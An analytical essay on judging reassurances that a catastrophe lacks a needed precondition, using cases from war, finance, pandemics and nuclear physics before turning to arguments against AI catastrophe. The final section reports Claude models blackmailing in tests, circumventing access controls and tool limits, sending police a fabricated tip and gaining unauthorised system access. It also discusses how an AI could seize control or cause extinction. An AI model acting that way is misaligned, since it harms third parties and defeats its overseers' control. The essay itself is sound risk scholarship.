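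Accuracy can also mean how well a model ranks countries by risk. The US government's Political Instability Task Force has used models like this one to make forecasts since about 2005. Slides from Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, put the task force's accuracy at roughly 80% on a measure called AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen country that becomes unstable than to a randomly chosen country that doesn't. Guessing would score 50%. Two models with the same AUC can still differ in how many upheavals happen in the countries they score lowest, so a low score from one can be more reassuring than a low score from the other.

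Accuracy can also decline. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues retested the Goldstone model in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) and found that it did relatively poorly in recent years. The Arab uprisings that began in 2010 did not explain all of the decline, although they broke out in autocracies, which the model had treated as fairly stable. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. If so, a miss rate measured in one period may be too low for the next.

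Ward (2013) notes that conflict scholars had given forecasting much less attention than explanation, and reassesses a well-known civil war model by how well it predicts. Such tests matter because researchers have so many preconditions to choose from in hindsight. According to Parus Analytics, the task force has collected 2,700 variables, only a few of which turned out to be important. If 2,700 unrelated traits were each present half the time, about 84 would be present in all of any five upheavals by chance.

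### Swine flu in 1976

Correct reassurances about disease are harder to count, but at least one is well documented. In January 1976 a flu virus from pigs infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Thirteen became seriously ill and one of them died. Blood tests later suggested that about 230 had caught the virus. Scientists thought it was related to the 1918 flu virus, and few people under 50 had any immunity to it. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

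By then the virus had disappeared from the base, and health officials had found no outbreak anywhere else. This was good evidence that the virus could not spread well enough to cause a pandemic, because otherwise its spread would have been hard to miss. If infections had doubled every four days from 230, there would have been more than 300,000 after six weeks, and even doubling every eight days would have produced almost 9,000.

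The evidence was stronger still by October, when vaccinations began, because the southern hemisphere's winter flu season had passed without an outbreak of the virus. Suppose someone in February had put the chance of a pandemic at 10%, and the chance that a pandemic virus would cause an outbreak elsewhere by October at 90%. Finding no such outbreak should have lowered the first estimate to about 1%.

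The programme went ahead anyway and vaccinated more than 40 million people before officials suspended it in December. No pandemic came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

Officials started early because manufacturers needed months to produce the vaccine, flu usually fades in the summer, and the 1918 pandemic had been deadliest in the autumn. These were good reasons to make the vaccine in March but weaker reasons to inject it in October, especially as the 1918 virus had already spread widely by the spring of 1918. Albert Sabin, who had developed an oral polio vaccine, at first supported the programme but later favoured storing the doses until the virus reappeared.

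The government later commissioned a study of the affair because of the vaccination programme. If officials had trusted the evidence that the virus was not spreading, few people would remember Fort Dix, and this correct reassurance would be missing from the count.

### Estimating the chance of a new route

Records like these measure how often catastrophes happen without a particular precondition. An analyst might try to do better by listing every way that past catastrophes came about and checking that none of them is possible now, but a catastrophe could still happen in a way that nobody has seen before.

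Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate, from past events alone, the chance that the next event will take a new pathway. This chance is roughly the number of pathways seen only once so far, divided by the total number of events.

To see why this works, suppose that each past event in turn had been the last to happen. It would have been a surprise if no other event had taken the same pathway. So if 3 of 20 past events each took a pathway that no other event took, those 3 would have been surprises, and the next event has about a 15% chance of being one too, assuming that future events resemble past ones.

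On the loose definition, 41 of the 50 financial crises that Greenwood and colleagues counted followed a boom and seven followed an earlier crisis. If the other two each took a pathway of their own, the estimated chance that the next crisis takes a new pathway is fairly low, at 2 in 50, or 4%.

Pandemics are harder because there have been so few. Counting the milder outbreak of 1977, influenza caused five between 1918 and 2009, and COVID-19 makes six. The estimate can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how one sorts them:

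| How one sorts the six pandemics | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next is a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| All are respiratory viruses to which many people had no immunity | 0 | 0% |
| Influenza (5), coronavirus (1) | 1 | 17% |
| New flu subtype (3), known subtype from pigs (1), return of an old flu strain (1), coronavirus (1) | 3 | 50% |
| Each virus separately | 6 | 100% |

The figure also depends on what counts as a pandemic. With HIV added to the second row, two of the seven pandemics would be of kinds seen only once, or 29%.

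No statistical rule determines which row to use, but the purpose of the estimate can guide the choice. The first row has no surprises because its category is so broad, but nobody could ever declare that pathway closed, since animals carry a great many viruses to which people have no immunity. The last row is so narrow that every new virus would count as a surprise, which makes it useless too. Analysts should sort pathways at a level that somebody can check. Health agencies can check whether a new flu subtype is spreading, as in the third row, and at that level half of the past pandemics took a pathway seen only once. Six cases are too few to take the 50% literally, but they don't support an estimate near zero.

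### What people notice when causes are missing

People who rely on a list of preconditions could reserve some probability for causes that are not on it. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people do this. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use them to judge the safety of nuclear reactors and other complex systems, but the experiment used a more familiar failure, a car that won't start.

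One group saw a full tree with six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch, and on average gave 8% to "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The causes on the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so that share should have risen a great deal.

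| Tree | Share that belonged under "all other problems" | Share that people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 8% | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition and vandalism removed | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system and other engine faults removed | 61% | 23% |

The middle column comes from estimates by people who saw the full tree. With the battery, fuel and engine branches gone, people should have moved 53 percentage points into the last category, but they moved only 15. They spread most of the rest over the branches they could still see.

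Labelling may explain some of this. A person who thought of a flat battery but saw no battery branch might reasonably have counted it under the starting system. But labelling cannot easily explain the whole gap, because several of the missing causes did not clearly belong under any remaining branch. Asking people directly to consider how complete the tree was helped only partly. Experienced mechanics, who knew about batteries and ignition systems, made much the same mistake as everyone else.

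## What separates reliable reassurance from unreliable

The table compares ten reassurances about war, finance and disease. "Wrong" means that the catastrophe came anyway or grew far beyond what people expected.

| Case | Condition that seemed missing | What the catastrophe relied on instead | Adversary choosing the route | How fast the danger could appear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1973 | Long-range bombers and Scuds | Anti-aircraft missiles and a smaller war | Yes | Months to change the plan, years to get the aircraft | Wrong |
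| Ukraine, 2022 | A much larger, fully prepared army | A plan that assumed a quick surrender | Yes | Weeks | Wrong |
| East Asia, 1997 | Government deficits | Private short-term debt in dollars | No | Years to build up, weeks to unravel | Wrong |
| American banks, 2007–08 | Depositors with a reason to run | Overnight repo lenders | No | Decades to grow, days to run | Wrong |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Bad loans | Losses on safe bonds, and uninsured deposits | No | A year of losses, two days of withdrawals | Wrong |
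| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Any earlier large outbreak | Late detection, and spread in cities and across borders | No | Cases doubling in 15 to 20 days | Wrong |
| Influenza, 2009 | A new subtype | An old subtype that had changed in pigs | No | Weeks | Wrong |
| British plans before COVID-19 | Spread before symptoms | Nothing, because the condition was present | No | Weeks | Wrong |
| Ebola in the United States, 2014 | Patients whom nobody isolates or traces | Nothing that lasted | No | Days | Right |
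| Swine flu, 1976 | Spread beyond one army base | Nothing | No | Infections could have doubled within days | Right |

Eight of the ten reassurances in the table were wrong, but the best-documented cases are mostly failures, so the table is more useful for comparing failures with successes than for estimating how often reassurances fail.

In seven of the eight failures, the catastrophe happened in a way that did not require the missing condition. In the eighth, British planners wrongly assumed the condition was absent. Both correct reassurances were about sustained spread between people, which every epidemic of these diseases requires.

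A substitute for a missing precondition can appear even when nobody wants a catastrophe. An adversary was choosing the route in only two cases. Sadat, for example, looked for a way to fight without bombers. But nobody designed repo lending to cause a panic, and it still created a new way to have a bank run. Viruses acquire new abilities without any aim. An adversary does make a substitute more likely, because he searches for one and can hide it.

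Speed does not separate reliable reassurance from unreliable either. Ebola and swine flu could both have spread within days, but the reassurance about them held because the condition was necessary and health workers were looking for it.

In all ten cases, the missing condition depended on people or viruses, both of which change. Two calculations from nuclear weapons work are a useful comparison because they depended on the laws of nuclear fusion, which do not change.

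### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. Fusion would release more energy and heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who soon headed the theory division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, studied the problem. He found such a reaction incredibly unlikely, as he recalled in an interview for Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

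Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test, known as Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works:

1. Two nitrogen nuclei fuse and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles.
2. The products hit other nuclei and heat them, which could lead to more fusion.
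3. The hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays.
4. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes.

The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. The 1946 report called the ratio of energy loss to gain the "safety factor". If the factor is above one at every temperature, any burning dies out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the factor fell to about 1.6 as the air heated to just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

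The three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, so their margin of 1.6 is less thin than it sounds, even with all life on Earth at stake. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they came close enough to touch, and that each fusion would release as much energy as possible. If only half of those collisions led to fusion, the margin would be 3.2.

No bomb could come near that temperature anyway. Wiescher and Langanke say that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, which is tens of thousands of times lower. A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air, because fast particles would carry energy out of a small one. The 1946 report put the necessary radius at 57 metres, and heating that much air to 10 MeV would take roughly a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb.

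The weakest part of the argument was its data. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not call ignition impossible when they tested the bomb in 1945, according to Wiescher and Langanke. Even in their 1946 report, Konopinski and his co-authors wanted more work done, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates, which were lower than those assumed in the report.

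The Lawrence Livermore laboratory repeated the calculation in 1975 after a magazine article revived the fear. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a hypothetical 375-megaton bomb, more than seven times as powerful as the largest ever tested. The physicists also assumed that nitrogen would fuse far more readily than measurements allowed. The reactions still stopped after producing less than 2.5% of the energy the bomb had released. The burning also did not spread in a hypothetical ocean of pure heavy water, whose hydrogen fuses much more easily than ordinary hydrogen.

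Batzel also gives evidence that does not depend on modelling a bomb. Some stars contain very hot nitrogen that has had billions of years to react, yet nobody has observed it fusing at an unusually high rate.

These measurements and observations are better evidence than the fact that the Trinity test left the world intact. If the test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to observe it, so survivors will always find that no such catastrophe has happened, however likely it was.

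### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and thought it would fall between 4 and 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, almost double their upper estimate. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

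The usual explanation is that the designers relied on a condition being absent. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very easily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert and thought it could not add to the explosion. But a fast enough neutron can split lithium-7, which also produces tritium.

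*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this story as an example of scientists who understood the theory but left something out of their model. The story is probably wrong, although it also appears in popular histories and internal Los Alamos documents.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirm that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test greatly underestimated how readily fast neutrons make tritium from it, and by July a Los Alamos physicist had produced an estimate more than six times as high, close to the modern figure. But when Los Alamos scientists simulated the test with modern software, they found that reactions in lithium-7 had added little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own software. Bates and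 Chadwick speculate that the real cause may be that the designers misjudged how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but they say the full explanation may never be known.

Bravo's designers did make a mistake about lithium-7, but it apparently wasn't the one that mattered. For seventy years, anyone trying to avoid another Bravo could have checked the lithium data and felt reassured while the actual flaw remained unidentified.

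Scientists at the same laboratory made both calculations within a decade, without good data. The argument about the atmosphere held up because they had deliberately overestimated the danger. Most mistakes would have made ignition look too likely, and a mistake in the other direction would have mattered only if it was very large. Bravo's designers needed to predict the actual yield, so an error anywhere could make their estimate too high or too low. Their range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed for an error of 2 megatons, but they were off by 9.

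### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give a formula for allowing for mistakes like this. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound":

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first part is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

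Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The possible flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, to the total risk. The case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so nearly all the risk comes from the possible flaw, and the total is about ten thousand times the claimed risk. Ord and colleagues use a smaller risk for the flawed case, 1 in 1,000, and get a total of about one in a million.

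With the same two assumptions about flaws, different claims lead to these results:

| Claimed risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in 100,000 |

The correction hardly matters for a claimed risk of 1%. When the claimed risk is tiny, the correction makes up nearly all of the final estimate, so lowering the claim from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes the total.

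A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Physicists are probably more careful, but a long argument gives them many chances to make a mistake. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Even if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

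That argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that the Moon and the stars had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but living observers would see a surviving planet whether or not such collisions were dangerous. Two researchers pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They repaired the argument and concluded that the risk was under one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument fails.

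The hardest number to find is the risk of catastrophe if the reassuring argument is worthless. Where a historical record exists, the base rate is the natural starting point, because someone who rejects the argument returns to what they believed before hearing it. If crashes happen in 10% of years and a missing precondition seems to reduce the risk to 1%, a one in ten chance that the argument is worthless raises the estimate to 1.9%, which is still far below 10%.

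Claims of far smaller probabilities need far stronger support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had studied whether CERN's Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No single human argument is reliable enough to justify that number. The physicist's written analysis was better because it gave no probability and offered several lines of defence. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown that charged ones are harmless. If both of those claims failed, the long lives of certain dense stars would still rule out a fast-growing black hole.

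A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the catastrophe would have a 1% chance of happening in that case, adding the second argument reduces the overall risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million. But arguments often share data and assumptions. If a flaw in one means a 10% chance of a flaw in the other, the second argument reduces the risk to only about one in a million.

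### Six tests

The cases and the formula suggest six questions to ask about a reassurance:

1. Does the missing condition block every pathway?
2. Does the claim rest on a mechanism, or only on past cases?
3. Can something substitute for the condition?
4. Has anyone measured its absence directly?
5. If the condition appeared, would there be time to act?
6. Is the claimed probability no smaller than the argument can support?

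A good way to check for other pathways is to try to describe the catastrophe happening without the condition. Nobody can describe a flu pandemic in which the virus doesn't spread between people. But in 1996 an economist could have described a currency crisis without a large government deficit, because Mexico had gone through one in 1994. An argument that rules out only one pathway is still useful, as long as people don't claim that it rules out the others.

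A mechanism explains why the condition matters, so it also shows what would have to change for the reassurance to fail. Officials who knew that isolating patients stops Ebola could check whether a particular hospital was isolating them. Knowing only that past outbreaks had stayed under 500 cases gave them nothing to check. But a mechanism covers only the pathway it describes. Deposit insurance stops insured customers from running on a bank, but it did not stop repo lenders from withdrawing their funding.

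Asking what a condition does helps in finding a substitute for it. Sadat wanted bombers to deal with Israeli air power, and missiles could do part of that job. A new flu subtype matters because few people are immune to it, but few people may be immune to an old subtype too. If nobody can think of a substitute, that is only modest evidence that none exists. Even experienced mechanics in the fault-tree experiment overlooked causes that were missing from the tree.

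Even when a condition is truly necessary for a crash, a report that it is absent is only as reassuring as the check is reliable. Suppose a crash cannot happen without P, but observers overlook P one time in ten when it is present. They will then report P absent before 10% of crashes. If the base rate of crashes is 10% and P is absent in 60% of quiet periods, the risk of a crash after such a report is still about 1.7%. Observers also need to check the condition itself, not a poor proxy for it. Thailand's published reserves, for example, were a poor measure of the dollars it could still spend.

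Reassurance based on a missing condition becomes less reliable over time. If the condition has a 1% chance of appearing each month, it has about an 11% chance of appearing within a year, so a finding that justifies calm this month may not justify it for the next year. People also need enough time to notice the condition and respond. Credit booms build up over years, so an annual check could catch most of them. Israel, however, needed at least two days to call up its reserves and had only a few hours' warning.

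The answer to the last question limits how confident we can be. When an argument rests only on a few past cases, Laplace's rule gives a rough limit. When it rests on a calculation, the lowest risk it can support is the chance that the calculation is flawed multiplied by the risk if it is. Israeli intelligence put the chance of an Egyptian crossing in 1973 at "close to zero", based on one man's reported intentions. If there was a one in five chance that he would change his mind, and a one in four chance that he would then attack that year, the estimate should have been no lower than 5%.

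The table applies the first five questions to five of the arguments.

| | Egypt, 1973 | East Asia, 1997 | Swine flu, 1976 | Ebola in the United States, 2014 | Igniting the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks every pathway | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Rests on a mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substitute available | Yes | Yes | No | No | None known |
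| Absence measured directly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, once doctors found the first case | Only from the 1950s |
| Time to act | Too little | Too little | Some, with vaccine in store | Yes | None |
| Result | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

All five arguments had a mechanism behind them, including the two that failed. In those two, unlike the rest, the absence of the condition did not block every pathway to catastrophe, and something else could replace the condition. In East Asia, officials had accurately measured a condition that the crisis did not require. The atmospheric case is unusual because nobody could have intervened once ignition began. An argument about a danger like that has to pass the other tests by a wide margin, so the missing measurements in 1945 were a real weakness even though the conclusion was right.

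The tests follow from the arithmetic, since other pathways, substitutes and poor measurements all raise the miss rate. That is a better reason to trust them than their neat fit with the cases, which isn't proof. Someone who already knows how the cases ended can always find questions that sort them correctly, just as an analyst can find a trait that all past crashes shared.

A fairer test would apply the questions before anyone knows the outcome, and two of the arguments from 2026 allow that. The low estimate for H5N1 bird flu does well on the first four questions, since a pandemic needs spread between people and researchers test for it in ferrets, but there would be very little time to act. Furman's argument against another 2008 rests on a mechanism and measured debts, but it covers only one kind of crisis, and hidden borrowing by data-centre companies might substitute for the missing precondition.

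### What unknown pathways can and cannot do

One objection is that nobody can list every route to a catastrophe, so every reassurance would fail the first test and people would have to treat every danger as likely.

An unknown route to catastrophe can be possible without being probable. Suppose that a kind of crash happens in 10% of years, and that 15% of such crashes come by routes nobody has listed. If all the listed routes are closed this year, the risk falls from 10% to about 1.5%, and checking those routes more thoroughly can't lower it further.

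Unknown pathways also don't justify an estimate above the base rate, which already counts crashes by every pathway, including those nobody foresaw. Only evidence that the world has changed, or that a new pathway has opened, should raise the estimate.

A new kind of bomb or collider has no base rate, so the objection is harder to answer in such cases. Ord and colleagues consider a critic who says their reasoning would make it unsafe to drop a pencil, since no one can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible way for a pencil to do that, disaster is just as likely to follow from not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply their formula to their own method and find that, even if there is a 90% chance the method is wrong, a report's risk estimate of one in a billion should rise to about one in ten million.

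How much a small remaining risk matters depends on what is at stake. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a house fire is hardly worth worrying about. With a population of 6.5 billion, the same chance of killing everyone on Earth is equivalent to 65,000 expected deaths, and Ord and colleagues concluded in 2008 that CERN's safety report should not be the last word on its new collider. But the figure of 65,000 depends on a guess that the risk would be 1% if the safety argument were flawed. If that risk were one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be between six and seven. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this number should be, so the formula is better for showing that a claim of one in a billion is too confident than for estimating the actual risk.

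## Claims that an AI catastrophe lacks what it would need

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or a war, so nobody can compare past cases to find the preconditions for one. People who argue that a precondition is missing have to work out from theory what the preconditions are. They mostly argue that killing everyone would be too hard for an AI, that an AI has no evolved urge to dominate, or that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

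### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count disasters that left survivors. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

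Vermeer summarises their reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*:

1. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, so an AI would have to reach even small, isolated groups.
2. The obvious tools are nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate.
3. Each tool either cannot kill everyone or would take an immense effort to use that way.
4. So an AI would find it very hard to cause extinction.

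The RAND team thought nuclear weapons would not kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI fired them all at the places that would burn most, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all the world's farmland. Vermeer calls such a war "cataclysmic" but expects some people to survive it.

To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to kill almost everyone. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion people, it would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. The RAND team still judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because engineered pathogens might come close to that death rate. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate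 themselves, so the AI would need another way to reach them.

Greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide would not, since people could move towards the poles. A few hundred million tonnes of the stronger gases could be enough, which is less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year. The AI would have to arrange their production without international monitors stopping it.

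To carry out any of these plans, the RAND team concluded, an AI would need all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after society collapsed, with nobody left to maintain it

Vermeer adds that somebody might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. He is sceptical of numerical forecasts and gives no probability.

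In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI might gain control partly by manipulating what people believe, or by stealing money and using it to hire people. Once in control, it could kill people by any method and take as long as it liked.

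The Rotterdam figure makes this look easier than it would be. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would need something equally able to enforce its orders. But the wider objection is a good one, because an AI that ruled a country would already control its physical systems and have people working for it, which is most of what RAND says it needs. Whether an AI could gain that kind of power matters more than how many people a particular weapon can kill.

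One commenter defended the RAND team's narrow scope, saying that loss of control would not make nuclear weapons deadlier, and asked for a concrete example of another method. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill the rest, and that past genocides needed little technology.

The AI might not need the aim of causing extinction, because a person could supply it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of almost everyone by who intends it: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. Only one of the five requires the AI to intend the deaths. Vermeer says that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. That is plausible for the methods he considers, but it doesn't rule out an obedient AI carrying out someone else's plan.

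### No evolved drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that an AI would have no reason to want power:

1. People want to dominate others because natural selection favoured that urge in a social species.
2. AI systems did not evolve that way, and intelligence alone does not produce the urge.
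3. So an AI will not try to dominate people unless somebody gives it that urge.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a more qualified argument in reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection among AI systems would favour selfish ones. They say that people choose which systems to keep, much as breeders choose dogs, and can select for obedience. They agree that AI could become very dangerous if systems went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

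Their reply answers Hendrycks well, but many people who worry about AI expect it to seek power for another reason. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. An AI cannot finish any task if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Money and computing power are also useful for most tasks. If this is right, having a task could substitute for an evolved drive, much as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles partly substituted for bombers in 1973.

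Human writing could be another substitute. When Anthropic investigated why its Claude models had resorted to blackmail in tests, it concluded that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Claude did not evolve a desire to survive, but it learned from text by people who did, and they had written about it a great deal. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, so this substitute may be fairly easy to deal with once somebody notices it.

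There is also evidence of harmful conduct on ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four things that Claude models did on real websites and servers although nobody had intended it:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a fee or an access token to reach data
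- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

In most cases Claude could not finish a task within its limits and worked around them instead of stopping. In one case it sent a police department a made-up tip about a homicide, which began "I may have information regarding this case" (quoted in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)).

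Anthropic calls the incidents' real-world impact minimal and thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of them. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not publish the number of incidents or how often they happened.

A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. The investigators attributed the behaviour partly to biased reasoning about whether the systems were real, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task. They found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond the task or had tried to evade oversight.

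So an AI can behave harmfully without any urge to dominate. But the same investigation partly supports Zador and LeCun, because investigators looked for wider ambitions and found none. Evading a fee is very far from seizing power, and we can't tell from these incidents whether a more capable AI with a larger task would go that far.

They also do not show how common such conduct is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as those four. But a first scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million for closer review, so Claude probably had no opportunity to reach an outside system in most of the 481 million.

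### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the third argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but gave people time to adjust. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A new AI method changes society only after companies turn it into products, people adopt them and organisations change how they work.
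2. Every stage has a speed limit, so the full effects will take decades.
3. People will not trust an AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones.
4. So institutions will have time to notice dangers and adapt.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the missing precondition is sudden, widespread reliance on untested AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the paper as a forecast of the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A median forecast can be right and still give little reassurance about disasters, because most years pass without one.

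The incidents at Anthropic partly fit their account. Most of the October cases were found in a review of tests and did little damage, and Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. But Anthropic took until August to find one of the more serious incidents, which happened in January 2026. Rijo also notes that businesses are already giving similar AI agents access to browsers, forms and advertising accounts, so they have not waited for AI to become fully reliable.

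The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread and the speed limits. The group, which forecasts rapid AI progress, also objects to setting some dangers aside as "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with people's, by far the most speculative risk they discussed.

In May 2026 they limited what slow adoption is supposed to show. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs but not their view of misuse. An attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The danger of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

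They expect poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. For biological attacks, they point out that attackers need not only information but also materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, which governments can make harder to obtain, for example by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the "normal technology" framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity. One possible discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, though he was "not losing sleep" over it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected people and organisations to set the pace of change. They also wrote that institutions need serious reform and that resilience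 is the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Their latest position is therefore less reassuring than the word "normal" suggests. They think institutions can adapt if governments invest in adaptation, and they say governments have done little so far.

### How the three arguments do on the six tests

The table applies the tests from the previous section.

| | Too hard to kill everyone | No evolved drive | Slow adoption |
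|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks every pathway | No, and it covers only extinction | No | No |
| Rests on a mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substitute available | A person's intention, or control gained first | A task, or habits learned from human text | An attacker who uses AI directly |
| Absence measured directly | No | Partly, in investigations of incidents | Partly, in figures on growth and jobs |
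| Time to act | Perhaps years for greenhouse gases, much less for a pathogen | Depends on how soon people notice | Years for jobs, possibly very little for misuse |
| Claim no stronger than its support | Yes, "very hard" | Not if it means that takeover is impossible | Yes, for a median forecast |

All three arguments describe a mechanism, but so did the reassurances about Egypt in 1973 and East Asia in 1997. Like those reassurances, the arguments don't rule out other ways a catastrophe could happen.

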